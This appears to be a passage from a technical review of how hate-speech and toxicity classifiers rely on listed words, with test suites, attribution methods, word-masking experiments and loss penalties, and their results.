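General-purpose language models now do far better. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the suite to four models from Chinese developers in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026): DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models scored between 95.3% and 96.6% on balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on hateful and harmless cases. Perspective had scored 69% on the same measure, and the two versions of BERT about 56% and 57%.

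Some of the old errors remain. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms on statements about Black people were reclaimed slurs, and MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 statements that quote hate in order to object to it. Specialised moderation models may do worse on slurs, since *Policy Over Purpose* found that WildGuard, a language model trained to judge whether text is harmful, flagged every reclaimed use in the paper's set of posts. In another 26 cases, all four general-purpose models gave a different label from HateCheck's. Most of these were insults or threats that didn't target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage", so the models were applying a broader definition of hate rather than misreading a word.

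Wang and Song also used the templates to isolate the effect of the group name. They scored each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. For each template, they subtracted the average score for the other six groups from the score for the group being measured, then averaged the differences over all templates. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the other six versions, that template adds 1 to the total for women. If it also misses the version about Muslims, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Hy4's excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek's was 4.4. This measure controls for wording completely, but it can't be used for reclaimed slurs, which have no equivalent for some of the groups.

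The wording of the prompt affects these results. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which doesn't mention immigration status, Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) found that changing the definition changed the scores of three smaller language models, though not in a consistent direction. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its sentences in training. Melis and colleagues could rule this out for only one of their three models.

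Versions in other languages are less useful for testing reliance on slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and words that are merely spelled like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its results, nine fine-tuned language models caught at least 98% of the hate expressed with profanity but classified only 25% to 63% of the harmless profanity correctly. The scores on harmless profanity are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test had only eight cases. Still, high scores on swearing in English can't be assumed to carry over to other languages.

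### Deleting or swapping the word

Instead of writing new sentences, a researcher can edit real ones. The classifier scores a comment, the researcher deletes or replaces the listed word, and the classifier scores it again:

change in score = s(original) − s(edited).

Whether a change in score is a fault depends on whether the edit changes the human label. If "Go away, you idiot" scores 0.95 and "Go away, you halfwit" scores 0.30, the drop is a fault, because both are insults and only "idiot" is on the list. A similar drop would be correct if the edit removed the insult. A useful test set therefore includes sentences in which an unlisted insult replaces a listed one, and harmless sentences that contain listed words, which should score low.

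*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives an example in which only a name changes. A toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. With a cut-off of 0.75, the model would flag only the first two sentences.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) applies the same idea to group names and measures the gap in scores between the original comment and its edited versions. The paper notes that some comments are toxic only with certain names, because they repeat a stereotype about the named group, so a good classifier should score those versions differently. One of its remedies is to require equal scores only for harmless comments, where changing the name is less likely to make the comment toxic.

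Deleting a listed word can leave a sentence that isn't normal English, such as "I felt like an when I found the keys", so the score may change because the sentence looks odd. A small change in the score is also hard to interpret, since a language model that can guess the missing word may still be responding to it. Replacing the word with an unlisted synonym keeps the sentence normal, but a small change may still be hard to interpret.

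Researchers can also rewrite whole texts. *DART* (2026) describes a method for training language models to answer questions about differences between groups. Among the trained model's answers whose hate scores had risen most, a hate-speech detector flagged 68.4%. After another model reworded these answers, the flag rate fell to 46.2%, while the share of appropriate answers hardly changed (91.2% to 90.1%). Wording clearly affected the detector's results. But texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower after almost any rewrite, so part of the fall may not be due to particular words. Many of the answers also had to name a group or repeat a harmful claim to refute it, which limits how far rewording can lower the flag rate.

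### Attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a classifier's score. Many use gradients, which show how the score would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a text inside the model. Gradient-based methods need access to the model but no edited sentences.

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, applied a gradient method to RoBERTa, trained on 36,000 comments from Civil Comments. They wanted to know whether the classifier relied too much on five concepts, such as "insult" and "threat". For each concept they trained a second model to detect it and calculated a concept gradient:

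CG = (∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the toxicity score and ∇g is the gradient of the concept score. The result estimates how much the toxicity score rises when the concept score rises by one unit. If ∇f is (0.6, 0.2) and ∇g is (2, 0), CG is 1.2 / 4, or 0.3.

To link concepts to words, Garg and colleagues asked a language model which words had caused the classifier's 232 errors on 10,000 test comments. The answers contained 786 different words, which the language model sorted into groups, and the researchers kept five. They then calculated a Word-Concept Alignment (WCA) score for each group of words and each concept:

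WCA = average of |CG| over all texts that contain a word from the group.

If three comments contain such a word and have concept gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the WCA score is 0.2. For the first group of words, the scores were highest for "insult".

A high WCA score doesn't show that the words caused any errors. Taking absolute values hides whether the concept pushed the toxicity score up or down. The formula also averages over all comments with the words, including those that the classifier got right, without comparing them with comments that lack the words. No one removed the words that the language model guessed were responsible to test whether it was right. The measured influence also depends on the attribution method. On harmless comments that the classifier had wrongly flagged, concept gradients gave "obscene" a small negative influence, while an older technique, concept activation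 vectors, gave it a small positive one.

The study also used 1,000 abusive sentences, written by a language model, that avoid the words in the first group. One example is "I've seen better work from a kindergartener". These sentences would have made a good test of whether the classifier could recognise implicit abuse, but Garg and colleagues added them to the training data instead. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 comments, once with the new sentences and once without, and tested both versions on 200 comments from another source. Adding the sentences increased errors from 18 to 24, although the researchers write in their discussion that it reduced them. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 and misses stayed at 9.

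Six more errors in 200 comments is a small difference. One likely reason is that the new sentences raised the toxic share of the training data from 50% to 60%, which encourages a classifier to flag more comments. The researchers chose not to add harmless sentences containing the listed words because they considered such words inherently toxic, although their own test data included one, "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team".

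Language models can also explain their decisions. In Wang and Song's test, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Such explanations can reveal inconsistent standards, but they aren't reliable evidence of how the model reached its answer, and Wang and Song don't treat them as such.

### Comparing what two sets of labels reward

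The tests above examine a classifier. The diagnostic in Hassan's *The Divergence Hypothesis* examines labels, by asking whether one set rewards attention to vocabulary more than another does. It was built for detecting distress in social media posts. Its lexical classifier, A, uses 500 short sequences of letters, and its style classifier, C, uses 154 features such as punctuation, negation and sentence rhythm. The Degree of Divergence (DoD) compares their macro F1 scores on human labels and on automatic ones:

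DoD = [F1(C) − F1(A)] on human labels − [F1(C) − F1(A)] on automatic labels.

On tweets with human labels, C scored 0.701 and A scored 0.661, a difference of 0.040. On tweets with automatic labels, C scored 0.504 and A scored 0.522, a difference of −0.018. The DoD is therefore 0.040 − (−0.018), or 0.058. A positive value means that style has a greater advantage over vocabulary on the human labels than on the automatic ones.

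Across all four of Hassan's datasets, the main estimate, with six grammatical features added to the style classifier, was 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.065). A separate permutation check of whether such a ranking of the classifiers could arise by chance gave a p-value of 0.092, above the usual 0.05 limit. Removing stress keywords from the human-labelled tweets also puts the lexical classifier at a disadvantage on those tweets, which probably inflates the DoD. The style classifier itself uses vocabulary, since 110 of its 154 features are based on categories of words, such as words for emotions.

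Hassan tested this last point by replacing words with their parts of speech. On Reddit posts with human labels, the style classifier's macro F1 fell only from 0.739 to 0.734. But a control that was supposed to destroy the useful information scored 0.742, so we can infer little from the test about what the classifier had been using. On the tweets, the control lowered the score from 0.701 to 0.621, while replacing words with their parts of speech lowered it to 0.666.

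The comparison would also work for toxic text, but the style features probably wouldn't, because they reflect theories about how distress affects language. A developer could instead compare a classifier that uses only the listed words with one that uses everything else. The developer would train and test both on the same comments, once with human labels and once with lexicon labels, so that only the labels differ. In the running example, the list alone has a macro F1 of 0.78 on human labels and 1.00 on lexicon labels. If the other classifier scored 0.75 on human labels and 0.70 on lexicon labels, the DoD would be (0.75 − 0.78) − (0.70 − 1.00), or 0.27.

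When labels come only from a word list, the diagnostic will almost certainly give a large value, because the list predicts those labels perfectly. It would be more informative for comparing two sets of human labels, such as one from annotators who were warned against judging by single words and one from annotators who weren't. Even then, relying on listed words isn't necessarily a mistake, because a listed word can be real evidence of abuse.

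## Experiments that hide the listed words during training

A classifier that never sees the listed words can't copy the list. In theory, it can still learn to rank texts by how likely they are to be abusive, as long as an abusive text's chance of containing a listed word doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Hiding the words has worked well in experiments on news articles and newsgroup posts. Toxic text is a harder case, and the main experiments on it have hidden group names and other non-abusive words while leaving slurs visible.

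### Deleting the words to find the wrong labels

Dong and colleagues studied topic classification, where a developer gives each topic a few "seed words" and labels a document with the topic whose seed words it contains. This is lexicon labelling with several lists instead of one, and ambiguous words likewise lead to wrong labels. One newsgroup post about pointless options on cars got the label "computer" because it mentioned power windows, and another about an abortion protest got the label "science" because it mentioned a circuit judge.

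Their method has five steps:

1. Label each document with the topic whose seed words occur in it most often. Leave documents without any seed words unlabelled.
2. Delete from each labelled document the seed words of its assigned topic.
3. Train BERT to predict the labels from the shortened documents.
4. Rank the labels by the probability that this classifier gives them, and keep the top half.
5. Train a classifier on the kept labels, let it label the remaining documents, and add its most confident predictions to the training data. Repeat this "self-training" for five rounds.

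With "windows" deleted, the car post still mentions cruise control, power seats and the rear-view mirror. The classifier should therefore give "computer" a low probability, which puts the label in the discarded half. The post then returns to the unlabelled pool, where self-training can give it a better label. Dong and colleagues describe deleting words only for the classifier that filters the labels. The final classifier can still learn that "windows" often indicates computing, but from labels that are more often right.

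### Why confidence fails without deletion

Seed matching mislabelled between 11% and 32% of the matched documents in the six datasets that Dong and colleagues used. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts that they sorted into five broad topics, training on only the correct seed labels instead of all of them raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.6%.

A common way to find wrong labels is to train a classifier on all the labels and distrust those to which it assigns a low probability. This works poorly when the labels come from matching seed words. The classifier learns to associate "windows" with the label "computer", so it is as confident in that label for a post about car windows as for a post about software.

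Dong and colleagues ran a control experiment to find out why a classifier's confidence was a poor guide to which seed labels were wrong. They took the same documents with their true labels and changed some labels at random, matching the error rate of seed matching overall, within each topic, and for each pair of topics that it confused. The confidence of a classifier trained on these labels was a good guide to which ones were wrong. The problem with the seed labels was therefore the link between each error and a visible word, not the number of errors. Deleting the seed words restored much of the usefulness of the classifier's confidence, so the labels that it ranked highest contained fewer errors.

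The table gives the final macro F1 on the five topic datasets. For the "correct labels only" column, Dong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every mislabelled example, which a developer without human labels couldn't do. Random deletion is a variant for when the seed words are unknown.

| Dataset | Wrong seed labels | Correct labels only | Seed deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
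| AG News, 4 topics | 16.3% | 0.862 | 0.842 | 0.861 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 12.5% | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.848 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 25.7% | 0.811 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 11.5% | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.833 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 31.8% | 0.920 | 0.794 | 0.796 |

On the five-topic version of 20 Newsgroups, seed deletion reached 86.4% accuracy, recovering 6.3 of the 10.5 points lost to wrong labels. On the 26-topic New York Times data, filtering after deletion beat filtering with an ordinary classifier by about 0.2 in macro F1. Results on both versions of the New York Times data are still far below the ideal. More elaborate methods of labelling without human annotators did better on some datasets. One of them, X-Class, which compares documents with topic names by meaning, scored 0.933 on the five-topic New York Times data.

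### Deleting words at random

A developer may not know which words produced the labels, for instance because someone else built the dataset and didn't publish the list. In that case, Dong and colleagues delete most of the words in every document at random. A document usually contains only one or two seed words but many others that indicate its topic, so this often removes all the seed words and leaves some of the others.

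Suppose a document has s seed words and c other informative words, and each word disappears independently with probability p. All the seeds disappear with probability p^s. At least one informative word survives with probability 1 − p^c. The chance of both is

r = p^s · (1 − p^c).

If p is too low, a seed word tends to survive, and if it is too high, nothing useful does. Setting the derivative of r to zero gives p^c = s / (s + c), so the best deletion ratio is

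p* = (s / (s + c))^(1/c),

and the chance of success at that ratio is (p*)^s · c / (s + c).

The next table applies the formula to documents with one seed word. The first three values of c are Dong and colleagues' estimates for the median labelled document. They counted everything as informative except punctuation and common function words such as "the".

| Document | Informative words (c) | Best deletion ratio | Chance of success |
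|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times article | 462 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AG News item | 27 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Film review excerpt | 13 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Short comment | 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

"Go away, you idiot" is an example of the last row if "go" and "away" count as informative. At the best ratio, "idiot" stays visible in 42% of copies, and all three words are hidden in 19%. Only the remaining 38% are useful for training, because they hide "idiot" and leave at least one informative word visible. For a comment with two listed words and two informative ones, the best ratio makes only 25% of copies useful.

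The best deletion ratios were about 0.9 or higher, and somewhat lower for the datasets with short texts, as the formula predicts. Random deletion beat seed deletion on three of the five topic datasets, so it must do more than remove seeds. Dong and colleagues tested this on both versions of 20 Newsgroups. When they deleted words at random but always kept the seeds, performance fell well below that of ordinary random deletion, although the documents differed by only a word or two. When they deleted all the seeds first and then deleted other words at random, performance was only slightly better than with ordinary random deletion. Removing the seeds therefore explains an important part of the benefit. The rest probably comes from training on many fragmentary texts, which makes it harder for a classifier to memorise any of them.

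Random deletion doesn't fix every kind of bad label. Dong and colleagues also tried it on labels from X-Class, which don't come from matching words, and saw no significant improvement. It could in principle help with a dataset whose annotators reacted to particular slurs, but these results alone aren't enough reason to expect that.

### From news topics to insults

The six datasets cover news topics, newsgroup posts and film reviews. None has toxicity labels, and there are good reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over in full to toxicity classification.

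A news article repeats its topic in dozens of words, so deleting one of them removes little information. In "Your brother is an idiot", the listed word, "idiot", is the only abusive one. Without it, the sentence could end in a compliment, so a classifier that sees only the remaining words has no basis for predicting the correct label, "toxic". Filtering by confidence would then tend to discard correct labels on plain insults and keep those on comments that are hostile throughout.

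Length is a smaller problem than it first appears. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) gives average lengths of 17 and 20 words for the posts in two hate-speech datasets. If half of those words are informative, c is about 9, and random deletion succeeds 70% of the time. But half may be too high for abusive posts. Most of the nouns and verbs in a news item point to its topic, while few of the words in an insulting tweet may point to abuse. Messages in game chat are often only a few words long, so random deletion does poorly on them even if half of their words are informative.

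The labels differ too. Each of Dong and colleagues' topics has its own seed words, and a document without any stays unlabelled until self-training. Lexicon labelling puts implicit abuse in the harmless class because it contains no listed words, so deleting those words during training leaves it unchanged. A filter might still catch some implicit abuse if its wording resembles that of comments that had a listed word deleted.

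### Hiding group names in hate-speech data

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) report the most thorough test on toxic text in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* They used four human-labelled English datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab (a social network with little moderation) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). They chose datasets whose creators had avoided relying on keyword searches, but many harmless words were still associated with hate.

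Ramponi and Tonelli used a version of PMI to rank words and word fragments by how strongly they predicted hate across all four platforms, and two annotators sorted the top 200. The researchers hid those they considered spurious: 40 that mostly name groups, such as "muslim" and "women", and 82 generic ones, such as "people", "streets" and common word endings. Slurs, swear words and words like "kill" stayed in the training text. The researchers either deleted the spurious words or masked them by replacing each with the same special marker. They then trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four, with every word visible.

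The table shows the averages. The false-positive rate covers only harmless posts that mention a group name.

| Hidden in training | Macro F1, same platform | False-positive rate, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | False-positive rate, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.736 | 17.4% | 0.640 | 23.6% |
| Group names, deleted | 0.720 | 13.3% | 0.626 | 17.2% |
| Group names, masked | 0.723 | 9.1% | 0.620 | 11.8% |
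| Generic words, deleted | 0.727 | 18.0% | 0.639 | 25.6% |
| Generic words, masked | 0.728 | 16.5% | 0.639 | 23.2% |

Masking group names roughly halved the false alarms and reduced them in all 12 pairings of a training platform with a different test platform. Deletion reduced them in 10 of the 12. But F1 also fell slightly. Since fewer false alarms should raise F1, the drop suggests that the classifiers missed more hate. The tradeoff was sharpest for the classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, where masking cut the false-positive rate from 40.2% to 11.6% but lowered macro F1 from 0.677 to 0.631. Much of the hate on Stormfront is about race, so a group name there is some evidence of hate, though weak. Hiding the generic words changed little on average, so having fewer spurious words in the training data doesn't guarantee better results on new platforms.

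Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking worked better than deletion because the classifier associates hate with the marker that replaces "muslim", and this marker never occurs in the test data. When they delete the word, the classifier can instead associate hate with the words that usually surround it.

The same mechanism could ruin a classifier trained on lexicon labels. If a developer replaced every listed word with a marker, every text labelled toxic would contain the marker and no text labelled harmless would. The classifier could then predict all the labels from the marker and learn nothing else. It might flag almost nothing in use, where no text contains the marker. Human labels prevent this because group names occur in both hateful and harmless posts. Deleting the listed words would cause a milder form of the problem, since only texts labelled toxic would have gaps. Dong and colleagues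 avoided it because every labelled document lost a seed word, whatever its topic. A developer with a single list would have to delete or mask words in the harmless texts as well.

### Hiding words before the labels come in

During pretraining, their first stage of training, models like BERT learn to predict hidden words in unlabelled text. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that this makes them less dependent on single words later, because a model can use its prediction in place of the word, and the prediction relies on the context. Chiang proves that a perfect prediction carries at least as much information about the label as the word does, provided that the context fully determines the label, which it does not when the slur itself is what makes the text abusive.

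Chiang tested the argument on hate-speech training data in which every hateful text contained a group name. He reset all of BERT except its word representations, pretrained it on the training texts under several masking rules, and then trained it on the labels. The false-positive rates below are for test texts that mention a group without being offensive about it.

| Pretraining | False-positive rate | Accuracy on all test texts |
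|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 83.9% |
| Any word may be masked | 25.1% | 83.1% |
| Group names never masked | 32.5% | 84.1% |
| As many random words never masked | 25.7% | 83.3% |
| Group names always replaced with an "unknown word" marker | 21.7% | 82.4% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in which words were exempt from masking, so the gap of about seven percentage points comes from whether the model was trained to guess group names. Overall accuracy barely changed and would not have revealed the effect. The experiment used a small amount of pretraining on one dataset labelled by people. Labelling with a word list would have tied each listed word to the label much more tightly than this training set tied group names to hate.

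### Labels from a list

A direct test would be to label toxic comments with a word list, train one classifier with the listed words visible and another with them hidden, and score both against human labels. Neither Chiang nor Ramponi and Tonelli did this, because they used human labels. Two other experiments each include part of this test.

Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, labelled tweets as hateful if they contained any of 20 slurs. The list excluded ambiguous terms such as "gypsy" and "bitch". The researchers trained a neural network on these tweets and on random ones, without removing the slurs. A second program searched for new slurs that were at least 100 times as frequent in the hateful tweets as in tweets generally. The network and the program each then labelled more tweets, and both learned from these. The researchers modelled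 this method on Blum and Mitchell's co-training.

On 62 million tweets from around the 2016 US election, the combined system had an F1 of 48.9%, compared with 26.1% for the neural network alone and 19.7% for the growing slur list alone. The combination evidently found hate that neither part could find alone, so a network trained with visible slurs doesn't always just copy the list. Gao and colleagues had no version trained without the slurs to compare, so it is unclear how much better the network would have done that way. Their recall estimates are also shaky because they depend on a rate of hateful tweets calculated from only 31 examples in a random sample of 5,000.

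The closest recent test of hiding listed words is in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which tackles the related problem of detecting drug slang in forum posts, where "speed" may or may not mean amphetamines. The researchers labelled words automatically using a list of 46 unambiguous drug names. Their classifier, a version of BERT, takes a sentence with one word masked and predicts whether that word refers to a drug.

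Song and colleagues masked a word in every training sentence so that the marker would not reveal the label. In a sentence about snorting cocaine, masking "cocaine" gives a positive example and masking "nose" gives a negative one. They also masked nouns in sentences that mention no listed drug. The classifier therefore has to use the context.

They tested it on 1,000 human-labelled sentences from Reddit and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a closed online drug market. None contained any of the 46 names, so searching for the names on the original list would have found nothing. The context-only classifier reached an F1 of 0.628 on Reddit and 0.616 on Silk Road. Expanding the list with words of similar meaning gave 0.375 and 0.463, with high precision but a recall of only 24% and 33%. This is good evidence that a classifier trained on labels from a short list can learn to recognise words that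 aren't on it.

The context didn't always show whether the masked word was an illicit drug. "Oh boy do I love ___" could end in "ketamine" or "Fridays", and the classifier often mistook alcohol and caffeine for illicit drugs because people discuss them in similar ways. Song and colleagues therefore added a second component that uses the masked word itself, and gave it between 1% and 10% of the weight in the final decision. This raised F1 to 0.642 and 0.632. With a larger weight, the system overfitted to the 46 names and its recall dropped.

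A similar compromise might suit toxic text, where "you absolute ___" could end in a slur or in "legend". But an insult may lack clues like the doses, effects and prices that people often mention when they discuss drugs. The results also depended on the list, and recall on the Reddit sentences fell from 62% to 34% when only a random half of the 46 names was used.

Song and colleagues also tried training only on sentences whose context clearly pointed to drugs, which cut the positive examples from about 330,000 to 46,000. Precision on the Reddit sentences rose from 67% to 79%, but recall fell from 62% to 28%. Training on a random sample of the same size kept recall at 62%, so the loss came from the choice of examples and not from their number. This result bears on the filtering step in Dong and colleagues' method, because keeping only the most confident half of a set of toxic labels could also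 lower recall. The remaining labels would come from the most obviously hostile comments.

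## Experiments that change the objective, the examples or the labels

Developers can also leave the listed words visible and change the training objective (the quantity that training minimises), the examples or the labels. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used BERT, RoBERTa or simpler classifiers, so their scores are out of date. Most tried to reduce reliance on group names such as "gay" or "Muslim", not on insults, and most started from human labels. Both choices affect how far the results apply to word lists.

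### Penalising a change in score

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its predictions get worse, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss. Raisi and Huang (2019), in *Reduced-Bias Co-Trained Ensembles for Weakly Supervised Cyberbullying Detection*, added a penalty to this loss. Their harassment detector learned from 516 bullying phrases and a list of positive words, without human labels. The main loss pulls a message's score towards the proportion of bullying phrases among the listed terms it contains. A message with three bullying phrases and one positive word should therefore score 0.75.

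They tried two penalties, both for messages that contain a group name:

Removal penalty = −α · log(min{1, 1 − (y − y₋)})

Substitution penalty = α / (|S| − 1) · Σ (y − yᵢ)²

Here y is the message's score, y₋ is its score with the group name deleted, and yᵢ is its score with the name replaced by another from the same category, such as religion. The sum covers the other names in the category, |S| is the number of names in it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 10, the value that worked best, a message whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when the name is deleted gets a removal penalty of −10 · log(0.5), or 6.9. The penalty is zero if deleting the name doesn't lower the score.

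Raisi and Huang tested four versions of the detector on 2,777 harmless statements like "I am a Black woman", and on crowdworker-labelled Twitter conversations that mentioned a group. Some versions also used information about who talks to whom. Each cell gives the result with no penalty, with substitution and with removal.

| Version | False-positive rate on harmless statements | AUC on Twitter conversations |
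|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 84% / 77% / 0% | 0.629 / 0.674 / 0.685 |
| Word vectors and user network | 71% / 14% / 4% | 0.608 / 0.584 / 0.583 |
| Short word sequences | 27% / 3% / 0% | 0.551 / 0.591 / 0.538 |
| Document vectors and user network | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0.684 / 0.706 / 0.534 |

A detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on the harmless statements, so the AUCs are more informative. Removal lowered the AUC in three of the four versions. In the last one it fell almost to the level of guessing, although there were no false alarms to fix. Substitution raised the AUC in three. One likely reason is that substitution only requires different names to have the same effect, so the detector can still treat any mention of a group as a sign of risk. Raisi and Huang concluded that neither penalty suited the second version. They left open whether the large changes in some names'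 scores were desirable.

Neither penalty applies to the bullying phrases themselves, and extending them to those phrases would be hard. Deleting all three phrases from the message above changes its target score from 0.75 to 0, so a removal penalty on them would work directly against the main loss. This method can stop a detector from treating "Muslim" as an insult because the word often occurs near one, but the detector can still learn the word list.

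### Penalising the importance of a word

The score can also change after a deletion because the classifier has correctly understood how the word combines with its neighbours. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to penalise only the word's own contribution. They measured the importance φ(w) of a word w as

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)],

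where s is the classifier's raw score for hate minus its raw score for non-hate. The average runs over many versions of the text x in which a language model has rewritten the words around w, so that the effect of any one context cancels out. The full loss is

L = L′ + α · Σ φ(w)²,

where L′ is the ordinary classification loss and the sum covers the group names in the text.

The researchers trained BERT on human-labelled posts from Gab. They chose 25 group names from the words that a simpler classifier associated most strongly with hate. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those names and assumed all were harmless. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

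| Treatment of group names | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | False-positive rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Deleted in training and testing | 67.6% | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70.2% | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64.3% | 69.4% | 9.9% |

Deletion and the strong penalty cut false alarms on news by about the same amount, but recall was nine percentage points higher with the penalty. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier can still use a name together with its context. But the strong penalty lowered precision on Gab, meaning that a larger share of the posts flagged there were false alarms.

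The advantage in recall didn't appear on sentences from Stormfront, where recall was 54.4% with no treatment, 57.0% with deletion and about 54% with either penalty. The false-positive rate on news started at only 7.7%, and the strong penalty lowered it to 4.6%. Recall varied by several points between runs, so small differences may be noise.

Training on Gab with the penalty moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, and moved "infection" up 2,556 and "poisoned" up 357. This suggests that the classifier gave more weight to dehumanising language. But a racial slur stayed in first place, and several other slurs moved up. Reducing the importance of group names may therefore have made the classifier rely more on slurs, which would help it find explicit hate but could hurt people who quote or reclaim them. News articles are a poor test of this because they seldom print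 slurs.

### Spreading attention without a list

Both methods so far need a list of suspect words in advance. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of an incomplete list. They applied Kennedy and colleagues' penalty to 4,000 English tweets with human labels for misogyny, then repeated the experiment after removing "woman" and "women" from the list of 24 names.

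Their alternative uses attention, the mechanism by which BERT updates its representation of each word with information from the other words in the text. A word that gives nearly all its attention to itself is hardly affected by its context. For word i, let aᵢⱼ be the share of attention that goes to word j. Entropy measures how widely the attention is spread:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · log aᵢⱼ.

Averaging over all the words in a text gives a value H for each of BERT's 12 layers. The loss is then

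L = L′ − α · Σ H,

with the sum taken over the layers, so training rewards the classifier for using more context. The researchers rescale the attention shares before calculating the entropy, which narrows its range. In a text of four words, evenly spread attention has an entropy of 1.39. Attention that falls entirely on one word has an entropy of about 1.27 after rescaling, instead of zero.

| Method | Subgroup AUC on template sentences | F1 for misogyny on real tweets |
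|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.710 | 0.702 |
| Importance penalty, full list | 0.781 | 0.605 |
| Importance penalty without "woman" and "women" | 0.686 | 0.437 |
| Attention term | 0.801 | 0.708 |

With two words missing from the list, the importance penalty did worse than no treatment. Its results varied widely between runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Even with the full list, it improved results on the templates but worsened them on real tweets.

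The evidence for the attention term comes mainly from these English results. On Italian tweets, ordinary BERT and both treatments had subgroup AUCs below 0.5. On a third dataset, where 88% of the tweets were hateful, the model with the attention term had an F1 of 0.919, but flagging every tweet as hateful would have given about 0.94.

The attention term has one clear advantage for this subject because it covers insults as well as group names. Classifiers trained with it correctly did not flag "I'm just a skank for understanding the basics of life!", which the other two methods flagged. But Attanasio and colleagues also count as a success an obscene insult to a man that their classifier did not flag, because the dataset labels only hostility to women. A general toxicity classifier should flag that tweet, so some of the improvement on this dataset would be a fault elsewhere. If the labels came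 from a word list, training would also still reward the classifier for detecting the listed word, however widely it spread its attention.

### Training alongside a word counter

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested a method that targets insults directly. They trained two classifiers together on about 86,000 tweets from the Founta data, with the hateful and abusive tweets merged into one toxic class. One classifier saw only how many suspect words a tweet contained, and the other, a version of RoBERTa, saw the whole tweet. Training scored their combined prediction:

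combined prediction = softmax[log p + g(x) · log b].

Here p and b are the probabilities from RoBERTa and the word counter, and softmax rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The learned weight g(x) determines how much the word counter matters for a given tweet. An extra term in the loss discourages weights that leave the word counter with little effect. Because the word counter already accounts for what the suspect words can predict, training encourages RoBERTa to learn from the rest of the tweet. After training, the developers discard the word counter.

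When the word counter covered swear words, the false-positive rate on harmless tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. On tweets with swear words, F1 dropped from 0.973 to 0.879 despite fewer false positives, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets. The false-positive rate on group names rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

To check whether poor training had caused the loss of accuracy, Zhou and colleagues put the word counter back. Accuracy returned to about 94.2%, so the swear words had carried information that RoBERTa hadn't replaced. They also tested the classifiers on 3,000 sentences in which the toxic examples contained almost no swear words. The classifiers trained with a word counter did better than ordinary ones, but none did well.

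### What it costs to ignore a word

The loss of accuracy follows from the fact that a listed word is evidence of abuse. In the running example, the list matches 60% of abusive comments and 4.4% of harmless ones. A match therefore multiplies the odds of abuse by 0.6 / 0.044, or 13.5, and the absence of a match multiplies them by 0.42. Before anyone reads a comment, the odds are 1 to 9. Let R be the factor by which the rest of the comment multiplies them, and assume again that the match and the rest are independent once the true class is known. A classifier that minimises errors flags a comment when the final odds exceed 1:

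- With a listed word, it flags the comment if R is above 9 / 13.5, or 0.67.
- Without one, it flags the comment if R is above 9 / 0.42, or about 21.5.
- If it ignores whether there is a listed word, it flags the comment if R is above 9.

In "You absolute idiot", the first two words give little evidence of whether the comment is abusive, so R is about 1. A classifier that uses the listed word estimates the odds of abuse at 1.5 to 1 and flags the comment. A classifier that ignores the word estimates them at 1 to 9 and misses it. Ignoring listed words therefore avoids flagging harmless uses but misses plain insults. In comments without a listed word, the lower threshold catches more implicit abuse but also causes more false alarms.

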